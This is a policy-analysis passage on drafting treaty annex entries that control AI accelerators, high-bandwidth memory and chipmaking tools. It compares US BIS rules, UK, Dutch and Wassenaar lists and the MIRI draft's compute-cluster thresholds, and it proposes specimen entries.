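A foundry often can't tell the TPP of a chip it makes for somebody else. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under paragraph (a) and are for data centres. They can overcome the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. They can also overcome it with an attestation that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, made either by an approved packaging company or by the foundry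 if it packages the chip outside China. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. If a process fits 90 million and the die measures 300 square millimetres, the estimate is 27 billion, and the chip passes because this is below the ceiling. The method overstates the true count, so it won't pass a chip that exceeds the ceiling. Transistor counts are a crude guide to AI performance, but the foundry knows the area and the process and can make the estimate without trusting its customer.

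The largest policy change came in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still fall under 3A090 and need a licence. On 8 December 2025, President Trump had announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

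Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is within one percent of the TPP limit, which BIS seems to have set to fit that chip. In 2023, by contrast, Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the limit already in place.

The January rule also makes it harder to sell chips made specially for China. To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and total exports of that product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A product with no American buyers therefore has a quota of zero. An annex could use the same test, but the parties to the treaty would have to agree on whose home market counts.

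Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample and confirm that its performance is no higher than the application states. This is harder than confirming that a chip reaches its advertised speed, because the laboratory has to consider whether a hidden setting could make the chip run faster. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip model's specifications since its launch.

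In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added controls on data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also restricts how foundries and packagers can overcome the presumption when they handle chips from certain designers. BIS's summary of the rule lists no change to the tiers, so as of December 2026 a limit of 4,800 still determines whether most data centre chips need a licence, and one of 21,000 determines how officials consider an application to sell them to China.

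### Counting clusters

The MIRI draft avoids much of this by adding up the performance of chips. It sets one H100-equivalent at a TPP of 15,840, so its monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is 253,440 TPP. It calls any set or network of AI chips above that threshold a "covered chip cluster".

An annex should state the unit every time, because figures in different units are easy to confuse. Sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and a single H100 has a TPP of 15,840. The figures coincide only because the first multiplies one chip's speed by 16 chips and the second multiplies it by 16 bits.

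Adding up TPP across an owner's chips removes most of the reason to build a chip just below a limit. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so an owner reaches the threshold with 108 H20s. Splitting an H100 into ten smaller chips doesn't help either, because together they still count as one H100.

The draft's networking limit of 25 gigabits per second is about 3 gigabytes per second, roughly 1/290 of the H100's own link speed. If machines training a model with 10 billion parameters have to exchange a 16-bit number for each parameter after every step, sending those 20 gigabytes at the limit would take over six seconds and badly slow ordinary training. Some methods exchange results only once in hundreds of steps and can use much slower connections. The draft covers those cases by also counting chips that are networked to work together at any speed, though an inspector will find it harder to check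 whether chips work together than to check a network cable.

The drafters chose the figure of 16 for reasons of price and detectability. It is also far below the scale of frontier development, which according to Scher and colleagues requires thousands of chips. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers contain 16 H100-equivalents, so a laboratory with two is exempt, because the rule covers only clusters with more than 16. A third server in the same building makes it a covered cluster.

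Because a shipment may hold a single chip, exports still need an entry for the individual accelerator.

### A specimen entry

The following draft is in the style of a nuclear trigger list. It reduces the four US tiers to two and keeps a design test as a backstop. Like the Zangger Committee's graphite entry, it leaves an end-use decision to the exporting government.

> **1.1 AI accelerators.** This entry covers integrated circuits, whether shipped alone or inside a card, server, rack or other equipment, that (a) have a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more; (b) have a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more, if the maker designs or markets them for data centres; or (c) are any other circuits, digital or not, that the maker designs or markets primarily for training or running AI models in data centres. It does not cover a finished graphics card for personal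 computers that has neither high-bandwidth memory nor a dedicated link to other accelerators, unless the exporting government has reason to believe that the card will go into a covered chip cluster. **Explanatory note.** TPP is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the larger number entering the multiplication. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. TPP is calculated for dense matrices, in the number format that gives the highest result, and summed over all processing units in the package. It includes any performance that the hardware could reach if somebody removed a software limit. Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies in the package that have non-planar transistors. If there are none, paragraph (b) does not apply. If the maker does not supply these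 figures, any circuit with 30 billion or more transistors is treated as meeting paragraph (a). The national authority rules once on each model and publishes the result. Cards exempt from this entry still count towards a covered chip cluster.

Paragraph (c) is meant to cover chips like the H20. The H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it outside both numerical paragraphs, but Nvidia clearly sells it to data centres for AI. The restriction to data centres excludes the small AI processors in phones, which a test of "designed primarily for AI" alone would cover.

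Paragraph (c) sets no minimum performance, so it would also cover some weak data centre chips that nobody needs to control. A minimum would exclude them but would give manufacturers another threshold to design around. Letting the national authority exempt individual models seems better.

### Four chips put to the test

The next table applies the specimen to four different products. The figures come from the makers' published specifications, but the Ascend's is approximate.

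| Product | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,285 | 8.7 | Meets (a), but exempt as a finished card |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | Area not published | Meets (a) |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | Area uncertain | Meets (a) |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (wafer-sized) | 250,000 to 2,000,000 | 5.4 to 43 | Meets (a) |

Gaming cards are the hardest case. The exemption lets a wholesaler ship thousands of RTX 4090s to shops without a licence, as it should, but a buyer who falsely claims to be a shop can easily collect the 48 that make a covered cluster. In late 2023, workshops in China reportedly removed the processors from such cards and mounted them on boards better suited to servers. The specimen entry covers a loose processor at a border, but these processors had already crossed as part of finished cards. A limit on quantity would help against large diversions,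 though any limit high enough for a wholesaler would also be high enough to supply a small data centre. In countries that have joined the agreement, the cluster rule provides a second chance to find the cards, but elsewhere the only safeguard is what the exporting government knows about the buyer.

The entry clearly covers Google's TPU, because Google designs it for AI and its TPP is three times the limit. The MIRI draft lists a group of 32 of these chips as an example of a covered cluster. Their combined TPP is about 470,000 (32 × 14,688), or 30 H100-equivalents, which is enough to qualify. But Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so a customer abroad can use thousands of them without importing any, and rewording a list of goods would not prevent this.

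The Ascend's classification would be hard to verify. Huawei sells its chips mainly in China, so the entry would matter only if China adopted it in its own law and its authorities classified Huawei's products honestly. Other parties would want to check those classifications, but they couldn't simply copy the January 2026 rule, which requires a laboratory headquartered in the United States. They would need one that both Washington and Beijing trusted. The 910C combines two large processor dies in one package, and the specimen adds their TPP together. Each die would have a TPP of about 6,000 by itself, so Huawei would gain nothing by shipping them separately.

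The TPP of a wafer-sized chip depends on which operations are counted. Foundries normally cut a wafer into dozens of dies, but the US company Cerebras keeps most of it in one piece of 46,225 square millimetres. It advertises 125 quadrillion operations per second for the WSE-3. If these are dense 16-bit operations, the TPP is 2 million, equal to that of 126 H100s. But Cerebras builds its chips to skip zeros, and the advertised figure probably includes a large gain from this. If the gain is eightfold, the dense TPP is 250,000.

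Either figure is far above 4,800, so the export entry works. The cluster threshold works less well, because the lower figure, 250,000, is just under the threshold of 253,440. Depending on how the authority reads the performance figure in the brochure, the owner of a WSE-3 has either eight times the monitoring threshold or slightly less than it. Excluding sparse figures is sensible for most chips, but it understates the performance of a chip whose main advantage is skipping zeros. The simplest repair is to have the authority measure such chips on a standard training task and use whichever result is higher.

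## Writing the entry for high-bandwidth memory

The US performance limits for accelerators leave out memory speed. In December 2024 the United States gave high-bandwidth memory (HBM) its own paragraph, 3A090.c.

An entry for finished accelerators restricts only their buyers. A country with an advanced foundry can make its own processor dies but may still depend on the three main HBM makers for memory. Micron ships its HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, as a tested stack, and the customer hires a packaging firm to join it to the processor.

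Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that the density of ordinary memory only doubled in the past decade, though it once grew about a hundredfold per decade. HBM gets its speed from elaborate packaging and costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard server memory.

### Two gigabytes per second per square millimetre

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced this measure:

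memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM with a bandwidth density greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, and the standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory, allows each line 6.4 gigabits per second, according to Mujtaba's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 High Bandwidth Memory Standard*. Dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives a bandwidth of 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes per second. A stack measures about 11 by 11 millimetres, or 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.8, which is above the threshold.

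Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* gives a bandwidth of more than 1,200 gigabytes per second for HBM3E, the next generation. A stack that fast would need an area of at least 600 square millimetres to escape the control. The table uses typical speeds and approximate sizes, but small errors in the dimensions don't affect whether such a stack is controlled.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | US treatment |
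|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 (graphics) | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Outside |
| GDDR7 (graphics) | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | Outside |
| HBM2, early version | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Covered, but may qualify for an exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | Covered |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | Covered |
| HBM3E | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 | Covered |

According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the threshold. The threshold therefore separates HBM as a whole from ordinary memory. Manufacturers have little room to do what Nvidia did with accelerators and make a slightly slower version for China. The threshold also doesn't need raising each time HBM improves, because faster stacks such as Micron's HBM4, advertised at over 2,800 gigabytes per second, exceed it by even more. Drafters would have to revisit it only when ordinary memory approached it.

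BIS chose to limit bandwidth density rather than bandwidth because a chip designer could get around a bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. If the limit were 800 gigabytes per second per stack, two half-size stacks of 410 each would fall below it and together supply as much bandwidth as one stack of 820. Halving a stack this way leaves its density unchanged, so it wouldn't avoid a density limit.

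The definition of area has a weakness, however, because the exporter divides by the area of the package if a stack sits inside one. An HBM3 stack in a package 21 millimetres square would have a density of 819 ÷ 441, or 1.9, and would fall outside the paragraph even though most of the package was empty. A buyer would have to remove the stack undamaged, which may be difficult, but an annex can easily avoid the problem by defining the area as that of the stack itself.

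### Who may receive it

The United States requires a licence to send HBM to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. Officials apply a presumption of denial to those companies, but a presumption of approval to a foreign company's own plant in China.

BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* waives the licence requirement for memory with a density below 3.3, which in practice means old HBM2. The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country and must have no Chinese parent. The finished chip's designer must buy the memory directly from the seller, who must ship it straight to the packaging plant, with no distributor involved. The plant may not be in a Chinese facility that makes advanced chips, and the finished chip must generally stay below the accelerator thresholds.

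If the packaging plant belongs to a company from the United States or a listed partner country, it confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them. Suppose a seller sends 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 9,880. The 1.2 percent gap exceeds the permitted 1 percent, so the seller must stop further shipments until it can explain the gap, and must report to BIS within 60 days if it can't.

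This is the closest thing in the US chip rules to the accounts that nuclear operators keep for uranium. It works because HBM comes in identical units that a packaging plant can count. But the one percent tolerance is generous when volumes are large. One percent of a million stacks is 10,000, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each.

The version of the exception that BIS lists as current dates from February 2025 and keeps the original terms. The HBM paragraph was still in force in November 2026, when BIS added its controls on foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster notes that the new controls cover the rest of 3A090 but not HBM, presumably because memory on its own is of no use in a data centre. A temporary licence that lets some HBM pass through Chinese factories into consumer electronics expires on 31 December 2026.

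Paragraph (c) does not cover HBM packaged with a processor if the package's "dominant function" is processing. The accelerator limits then determine whether the package is controlled. But every modern HBM stack already contains some logic. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*, for example, describes a Micron stack with twelve memory dies on top of a logic base die. A seller might therefore have argued that all HBM was memory packaged with logic, and so exempt. To prevent this, the US text states that HBM remains covered when it is attached to a logic die that serves as its control interface.

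Since January 2026, a Chinese company has had a chance of getting a licence to buy an H200, which contains six stacks of HBM3E, but officials still presume denial for a single loose stack. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China buying American chips instead of building its own. A treaty that limited total computing capacity would have no reason to treat packaged and loose HBM differently.

### Does memory matter more than arithmetic?

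Scher and colleagues acknowledge that HBM is important in training but judge that it matters less than arithmetic speed, which they use to measure computing capacity. Yet they suggest that monitoring of chip production start with HBM and logic dies. These positions are compatible because a component can be convenient to track even if it is a poor measure of a chip's capacity.

The judgement about capacity is more doubtful. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the whole model. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and takes 20.9 milliseconds. For a single user, that limits the H20 to 57 tokens a second and the H100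 to 48. The arithmetic for each token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip, so the H100's much faster processor hardly helps.

The result changes when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's request. By the same rough calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 300. At full load, the H100 would produce nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. Long conversations make memory bandwidth matter more again, because the chip also has to read stored data about each one. Which chip runs models better therefore depends on how the operator uses it, and neither arithmetic nor bandwidth alone is a fair measure.

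US officials have moved towards counting both, as the bandwidth ceiling in the January 2026 policy on sales to China shows. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that higher bandwidth also helps with training, because it lets developers train larger models, use their chips more efficiently and adopt designs such as "mixture of experts", which activate only part of a large model at a time.

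Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training a model and running it. The model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is the same work as answering users, so a chip that runs models well can contribute a good deal to training them.

This leaves a gap in the MIRI draft's cluster threshold. An owner can keep 107 H20s without monitoring, and when each chip serves only a few users, those chips can generate text as fast as about 128 H100s. Scher and colleagues could reply that their draft's limits are about training and that it permits people to run existing models. As of August 2025, they also thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. This reply gets weaker as AI systems do more AI research. The draft lets its technical body restrict memory bandwidth in monitored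 clusters, but that doesn't help with unmonitored ones.

TPP should probably remain the main unit, since it can be added up across chips and relates directly to the training limits. A second ceiling, on memory bandwidth, would cover chips like the H20.

### China's supply

One reason BIS gave for the control in December 2024 was that China's own accelerators relied on imported HBM. But it published the rule on 2 December and gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM paragraph. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers that month.

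Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so seven million would be enough for 875,000 chips. If the 132,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 were all 910Cs, they used roughly 1.4 million stacks, and Samsung's December shipment alone could have supplied Huawei at that rate for fifteen months. Other Chinese firms surely bought some of the memory, so it would have lasted Huawei less time than that. Still, four weeks' notice probably delayed the control's effect by about a year. An annex should apply to components from the day of publication, with exemptions for goods already in transit.

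Chinese firms used the time to develop their own HBM. ChangXin Memory Technologies, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory, was working on it in 2025. That September, Huawei announced that its 2026 accelerators would use memory of its own design, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second on one model and 4 on another, which would match the H20. Huawei gave no production volumes, which matter more here than speed because a few thousand good stacks aren't enough to equip a large data centre.

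If China comes to produce HBM in large quantities, an export control on it will lose most of its effect on China. A treaty entry would still be useful, because inspectors would then have to monitor Chinese factories as well as those of other suppliers. The US paragraph already covers memory that doesn't follow the JEDEC standard, so a similar entry would cover a stack of Huawei's own design.

### A specimen entry

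The specimen keeps the US threshold but changes how exporters measure area and when packaged memory is exempt.

> **1.2 High-bandwidth memory.** This entry covers (a) dynamic random-access memory of any standard with a memory bandwidth density greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre; and (b) loose memory dies and base dies designed for such memory or for bonding directly to a processor. It does not cover memory already joined to a processor if the package falls under entry 1.1 or the national authority has ruled that nobody could practicably remove and reuse the memory. **Explanatory note.** Memory bandwidth density is the highest bandwidth the hardware can reach, including any that a software setting disables, divided by area. For stacked dies, the area is the footprint of the stack, without any surrounding package. For other memory, it is the area of the package. A logic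 die that mainly controls the memory does not count as a processor. Exporters declare the number of units in each shipment, and packaging plants report how many they received, used and scrapped.

**Graphics memory.** Gaming cards use GDDR memory, which sits on the circuit board around the processor. Board wiring limits the number of data lines, to about 384 per processor according to Micron, so makers have had to raise the speed of each line. The fastest chips in the GDDR7 standard would reach 192 gigabytes per second, for a density of about 1.1. They fall outside the entry only because the specimen divides by package area for unstacked memory. Dividing by the area of the much smaller die inside might push the fastest versions over 2.

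If the entry leaves out graphics memory (GDDR), a company without HBM can still build an accelerator around it. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, which uses GDDR, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, a little over half the H100's, although it holds only 32 gigabytes. Covering GDDR would put every games console and graphics card under the entry, which seems too broad a control for blocking an inferior substitute.

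**HBM inside a finished accelerator.** An H200 falls under entry 1.1, so its six stacks need no separate licence. A weak processor packaged with good memory is a harder case. Chinese buyers reportedly imported HBM attached to cheap processors with solder weak enough that they could remove the memory. A seller could argue that processing was the dominant function of such a package, and the processor would be too slow to reach the accelerator limits. Under the specimen, the memory stays covered unless the authority has examined that model and ruled that the stacks can't be salvaged. Makers of network equipment that contains HBM would have to apply for a ruling, but only once per model.

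A future design might bond memory dies directly to the top of the processor, with no base die and no separate stack to export. The US wording refers to a "package or stack", and it is unclear whether a loose die awaiting assembly counts as either. Paragraph (b) of the specimen covers these dies when they are shipped to the plant for bonding.

After bonding, only the accelerator entry can apply to the product, and its numerical limits could miss a chip built mainly to run models. A processor with a TPP of 1,500 and 10 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth would fall below every US tier, yet it could write text for a single user about three times as fast as an H100. Entry 1.1 would cover it through the design test, provided the maker sold it for data centres. A paragraph covering any chip with a total memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second or more would be safer. That threshold is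 slightly below the bandwidth of the larger version of the A100 and slightly above that of the RTX 5090. It would also cover the H20 without any dispute over what Nvidia designed it for.

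## Writing the entry for lithography and other chipmaking tools

Controls on finished chips do little to constrain a country that can make its own accelerators and memory, which is partly why the MIRI draft puts stricter trade rules on chipmaking equipment than on chips. Whoever drafts its annex will have to specify which machines those rules cover, and can borrow from existing texts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, has long had an entry for lithography tools. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and the United Kingdom have since written stricter ones.

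### Wavelength and resolution

A lithography scanner shines light through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. So does a larger numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Control lists combine the two in one formula:

minimum resolvable feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

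K stands for everything else that affects sharpness, such as the angle of the light and the quality of the light-sensitive coating. For a regular pattern of lines printed in one exposure, the physical lower limit of K is 0.25.

An immersion scanner uses light of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the largest practical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. Its smallest feature is 50 nanometres when K is 0.35 (0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35) and 36 nanometres when K is 0.25.

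The Wassenaar entry covers a scanner if its wavelength is shorter than 193 nanometres or its minimum feature is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion scanner's wavelength is exactly 193 nanometres, so it doesn't meet the first criterion, and whether it meets the second depends entirely on K. If K is above about 0.315, the machine is uncontrolled.

The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) contains both versions. Entry 3B001.f, which comes from Wassenaar, sets K at 0.35, and the UK's own entry, 3B501.f, sets it at 0.25. The United States used 0.35 until October 2023, when BIS switched to 0.25 in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Dutch rules have used 0.25 since September 2023.

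| Type of scanner | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | Feature at K = 0.35 | Feature at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | 10 |
| Immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | 36 |
| Dry, 193 nm | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | 52 |
| Dry, 248 nm | 248 | 0.93 | 93 | 67 |

ASML advertises a resolution of 38 nanometres for its immersion machines, which corresponds to a K of about 0.27, so the lower constant is much more accurate. The 45-nanometre limit also happens to suit the MIRI draft, whose class of advanced chips begins at 28 nanometres. The finest wiring in a typical 28-nanometre process repeats about every 90 nanometres, with lines and gaps 45 nanometres wide. With K at 0.25, the limit separates machines that can print such wiring in one exposure from those that can't.

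### Printing one layer several times

Engineers have underestimated older tools before. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap, republished by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), put the 45-nanometre generation beyond the capabilities of optical lithography. The 2003 edition, also from the association, moved the limit to 32 nanometres. Factories have since gone well past both limits. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with immersion scanners and no EUV, and the Chinese foundry SMIC did the same for Huawei in 2023.

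They did it by splitting a layer's pattern between several exposures. Suppose a scanner can print lines 38 nanometres wide with gaps of 38, so that the pattern repeats every 76. The factory thins each line to 19 nanometres and prints a second set of lines midway between them. The pattern now repeats every 38 nanometres, with a gap of 19 on each side of every line.

This works only if the second set is placed accurately. An error of 1.5 nanometres changes the gaps to 17.5 and 20.5 nanometres, which a designer can probably tolerate, but an error of 6 nanometres changes them to 13 and 25, and many of the chips will fail. Engineers call this accuracy overlay. The control lists use "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern to one it printed itself. The UK's own entry covers an immersion scanner only if this figure is 1.5 nanometres or less.

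Overlay limits are a sensible but incomplete response to repeated patterning. Factories can also print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and etch away the originals, leaving two lines where there was one. The spacing then depends largely on the thickness of the film. Overlay still matters because the scanner has to align the cuts in those lines and the layers above and below, but deposition and etching tools do much of the patterning, and an annex that covered only scanners would miss them.

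Repeated patterning also takes more scanner time, about three times as much for a layer that needs three exposures. Restricting the number of immersion scanners therefore reduces a factory's output even if it can't stop production.

### Where the national controls differ

All the current controls cover EUV machines, and the disagreement is about immersion scanners.

| Control | Immersion scanners covered |
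|---|---|
| Wassenaar | None |
| United Kingdom's own entry | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less |
| Netherlands | Overlay of 1.5 nm or less from September 2023, and up to 2.4 nm from September 2024 |
| United States | Overlay of 2.4 nm or less since 2023; less accurate machines in a lighter entry since December 2024 |
| Japan | Advanced immersion scanners since July 2023, among 23 kinds of equipment |
| MATCH Act (proposed US law) | Any overlay |

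Wassenaar's members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them, so the other governments had good reason not to wait for an agreement there. The Dutch and Japanese rules don't single out China, but the American rules do so indirectly, by requiring licences for Macau and for a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China.

The 2023 American rule also reached some Dutch machines, because it required a US licence for scanners with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. In September 2024 the Netherlands took over the licensing of those machines. That same month, BIS added semiconductor items to the US list in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) to match controls that partner governments had adopted. Willing governments have arrived at similar entries by copying one another,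 but an exporter still has to check each list.

Some members of Congress want to remove the remaining differences by statute. The MATCH Act would have given allies 150 days to align their controls before the United States imposed its own on foreign-made tools (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*). Baumgartner (2026) proposed a version for the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that allows 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. This version would cover practically every modern scanner, because it reaches any foreign machine that has any controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to have been made with American technology.

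Baumgartner's text takes its minimum list of equipment from existing US entries but drops the overlay condition for immersion scanners, so even a machine from 2007 would be covered. The Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the sponsors softened a restriction on one kind of etching tool but kept the immersion controls in full.

The Dutch government called the US MATCH Act's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. It objects on both sovereignty and economic grounds, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026.

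This dispute is a bad sign for the MIRI draft, which would require both the United States and China to consent to each equipment sale and would at first give the Netherlands no vote. A Dutch government that resents one foreign veto over ASML's sales is unlikely to accept two, at least without a seat on the Council.

Baumgartner's text has two drafting ideas that an annex could use. One is a scarcity test: a tool outside the minimum list counts as "key chokepoint" equipment if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. The test could help decide which sales deserve the Council's attention, but it should not decide which tools are on the list. If a new manufacturer in a country of concern could make comparable scanners in high volume, scanners would stop qualifying just as inspectors needed to start watching that manufacturer.

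The other idea is to make officials justify omissions. The bill names several parts that the agencies must consider. If they leave one out, they must explain their method and certify that they have no information suggesting that it qualifies. A House committee text from April had a similar requirement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A government that had to sign such a certificate would find it harder to quietly keep its own manufacturers' products off a treaty list.

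### Deposition, etching, inspection and packaging

Entries for these tools tend to describe a manufacturing step. The UK list, for example, covers one kind of etching machine if it has a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements, so a manufacturer could avoid the entry by fitting 19.

Another UK limit would be much harder to avoid. It covers machines that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Factories use this process to make the newest transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel, because they have to remove layers of silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon between them. A machine with a much lower ratio would escape the control but would also do the job badly. Drafters should look for limits like this, where a machine that falls below the figure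 is much less useful to the buyer.

The deposition entries are narrower. One covers equipment for filling channels less than 40 nanometres wide with tungsten, and several others cover cobalt deposition. These entries are based on current manufacturing processes, so a factory that switched to other metals might not need any of the listed machines.

Among inspection tools, the UK controls certain scanning electron microscopes but exempts those designed to accept a standard wafer carrier, the kind factories use. The entry therefore seems aimed at people who photograph finished chips to copy them. The MIRI draft includes packaging tools, which may be the tools most closely tied to AI, but neither of the UK's main entries for chip manufacturing equipment does.

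### Is any of this equipment especially designed for AI?

A lithography scanner prints phone processors as well as AI accelerators, so it is not specific to AI. Most deposition and etching tools are equally versatile, and their manufacturers could truthfully say that they designed the tools mainly for customers outside AI.

Tools for stacking and packaging chips are more likely to meet the design test, since HBM and CoWoS packaging are used almost entirely for AI. Some firms sell bonding machines specifically for stacking HBM dies, and a regulator could easily prove this from their brochures. But related bonding machines also make camera sensors and flash memory, so here too the test would cover only part of the equipment.

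A design test becomes useful again if the purpose it names is a manufacturing process instead of AI. The UK list covers pellicles, thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, if they are "specially designed" for EUV lithography. It defines EUV as wavelengths between 5 and 124 nanometres, so the purpose has a physical definition, as plutonium does, and an engineer can check whether a membrane suits it. An annex could similarly cover equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making advanced chips, and define those chips by how factories make them. The entry would then openly include tools for making phone chips, so its duties would have to be light enough for that trade.

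The United States reduces the burden by basing some controls on the factory that will receive the tool. These controls apply only if the factory is an "advanced-node" plant, which Tom's Hardware describes as one making logic below the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, working memory below 18 nanometres, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. A plant making older car chips can buy the same tool more easily. BIS concedes that controls tailored this way tend to be more complex than broad ones. They also depend on the tool staying where the seller delivered it.

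### Parts, whole plants and repairs

A scanner reaches its buyer in dozens of crates, and a smuggler could order its parts separately. The UK entries therefore cover "specially designed components and accessories" as well as the machines. This wording is broad, but a customs officer still has to decide whether a mirror or a motor qualifies. Baumgartner's text gives examples, including light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers.

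The nuclear lists are more systematic. The current trigger lists name whole plants, such as those for reprocessing fuel or separating isotopes, together with the equipment especially designed or prepared for them. A supplier of a complete plant therefore can't avoid the safeguards condition by arguing that most of the pipes are ordinary. For centrifuge plants, the drafters also explained that they chose certain auxiliary items because these either touch the uranium gas or directly control the centrifuges and the flow of gas between them.

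Chipmaking has no such gas, but the resolution formula can serve the same purpose. The light source sets the wavelength, the projection optics set the aperture, and the wafer stage and alignment sensors largely determine overlay. The list should include parts that determine one of these three quantities and leave out parts that don't, such as cabinet doors. Only a few firms make the parts that are hardest to produce. Zeiss in Germany, for example, makes the optics for ASML's advanced scanners.

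Listing a whole plant is less useful for controlling exports, because an advanced chip factory contains hundreds of machines from many suppliers and almost no one sells a complete factory. It would still help with used equipment, since a company closing a factory may sell an entire production line to one buyer.

Controls on new sales also don't affect machines already delivered, but controls on servicing do, because scanners need regular recalibration and replacement parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the restriction on servicing existing equipment the critical part of the bill. Baumgartner's definition of servicing is very wide, covering remote and on-site work, from installation and repair to software updates, training and the sharing of good maintenance practice.

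The UK list is far more lenient here. It controls software specially designed for the use of listed scanners, but its entry for technical knowledge about chipmaking equipment covers only development and production. The list counts maintenance and repair as "use", so an engineer who only explains how to fix a scanner doesn't need a licence under that entry.

Withholding service would probably reduce a factory's output within months, though the owner could strip some machines for parts and train its own engineers. A treaty could make better use of servicing as a way to check where machines are. If the manufacturer may service a scanner only at the scanner's declared address, the manufacturer's engineers will notice when it is missing, and an owner who moves it secretly will lose their help.

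### Two specimen entries

The specimen separates tools whose sale the Executive Council would review from those that the Coalition Technical Body would approve and track.

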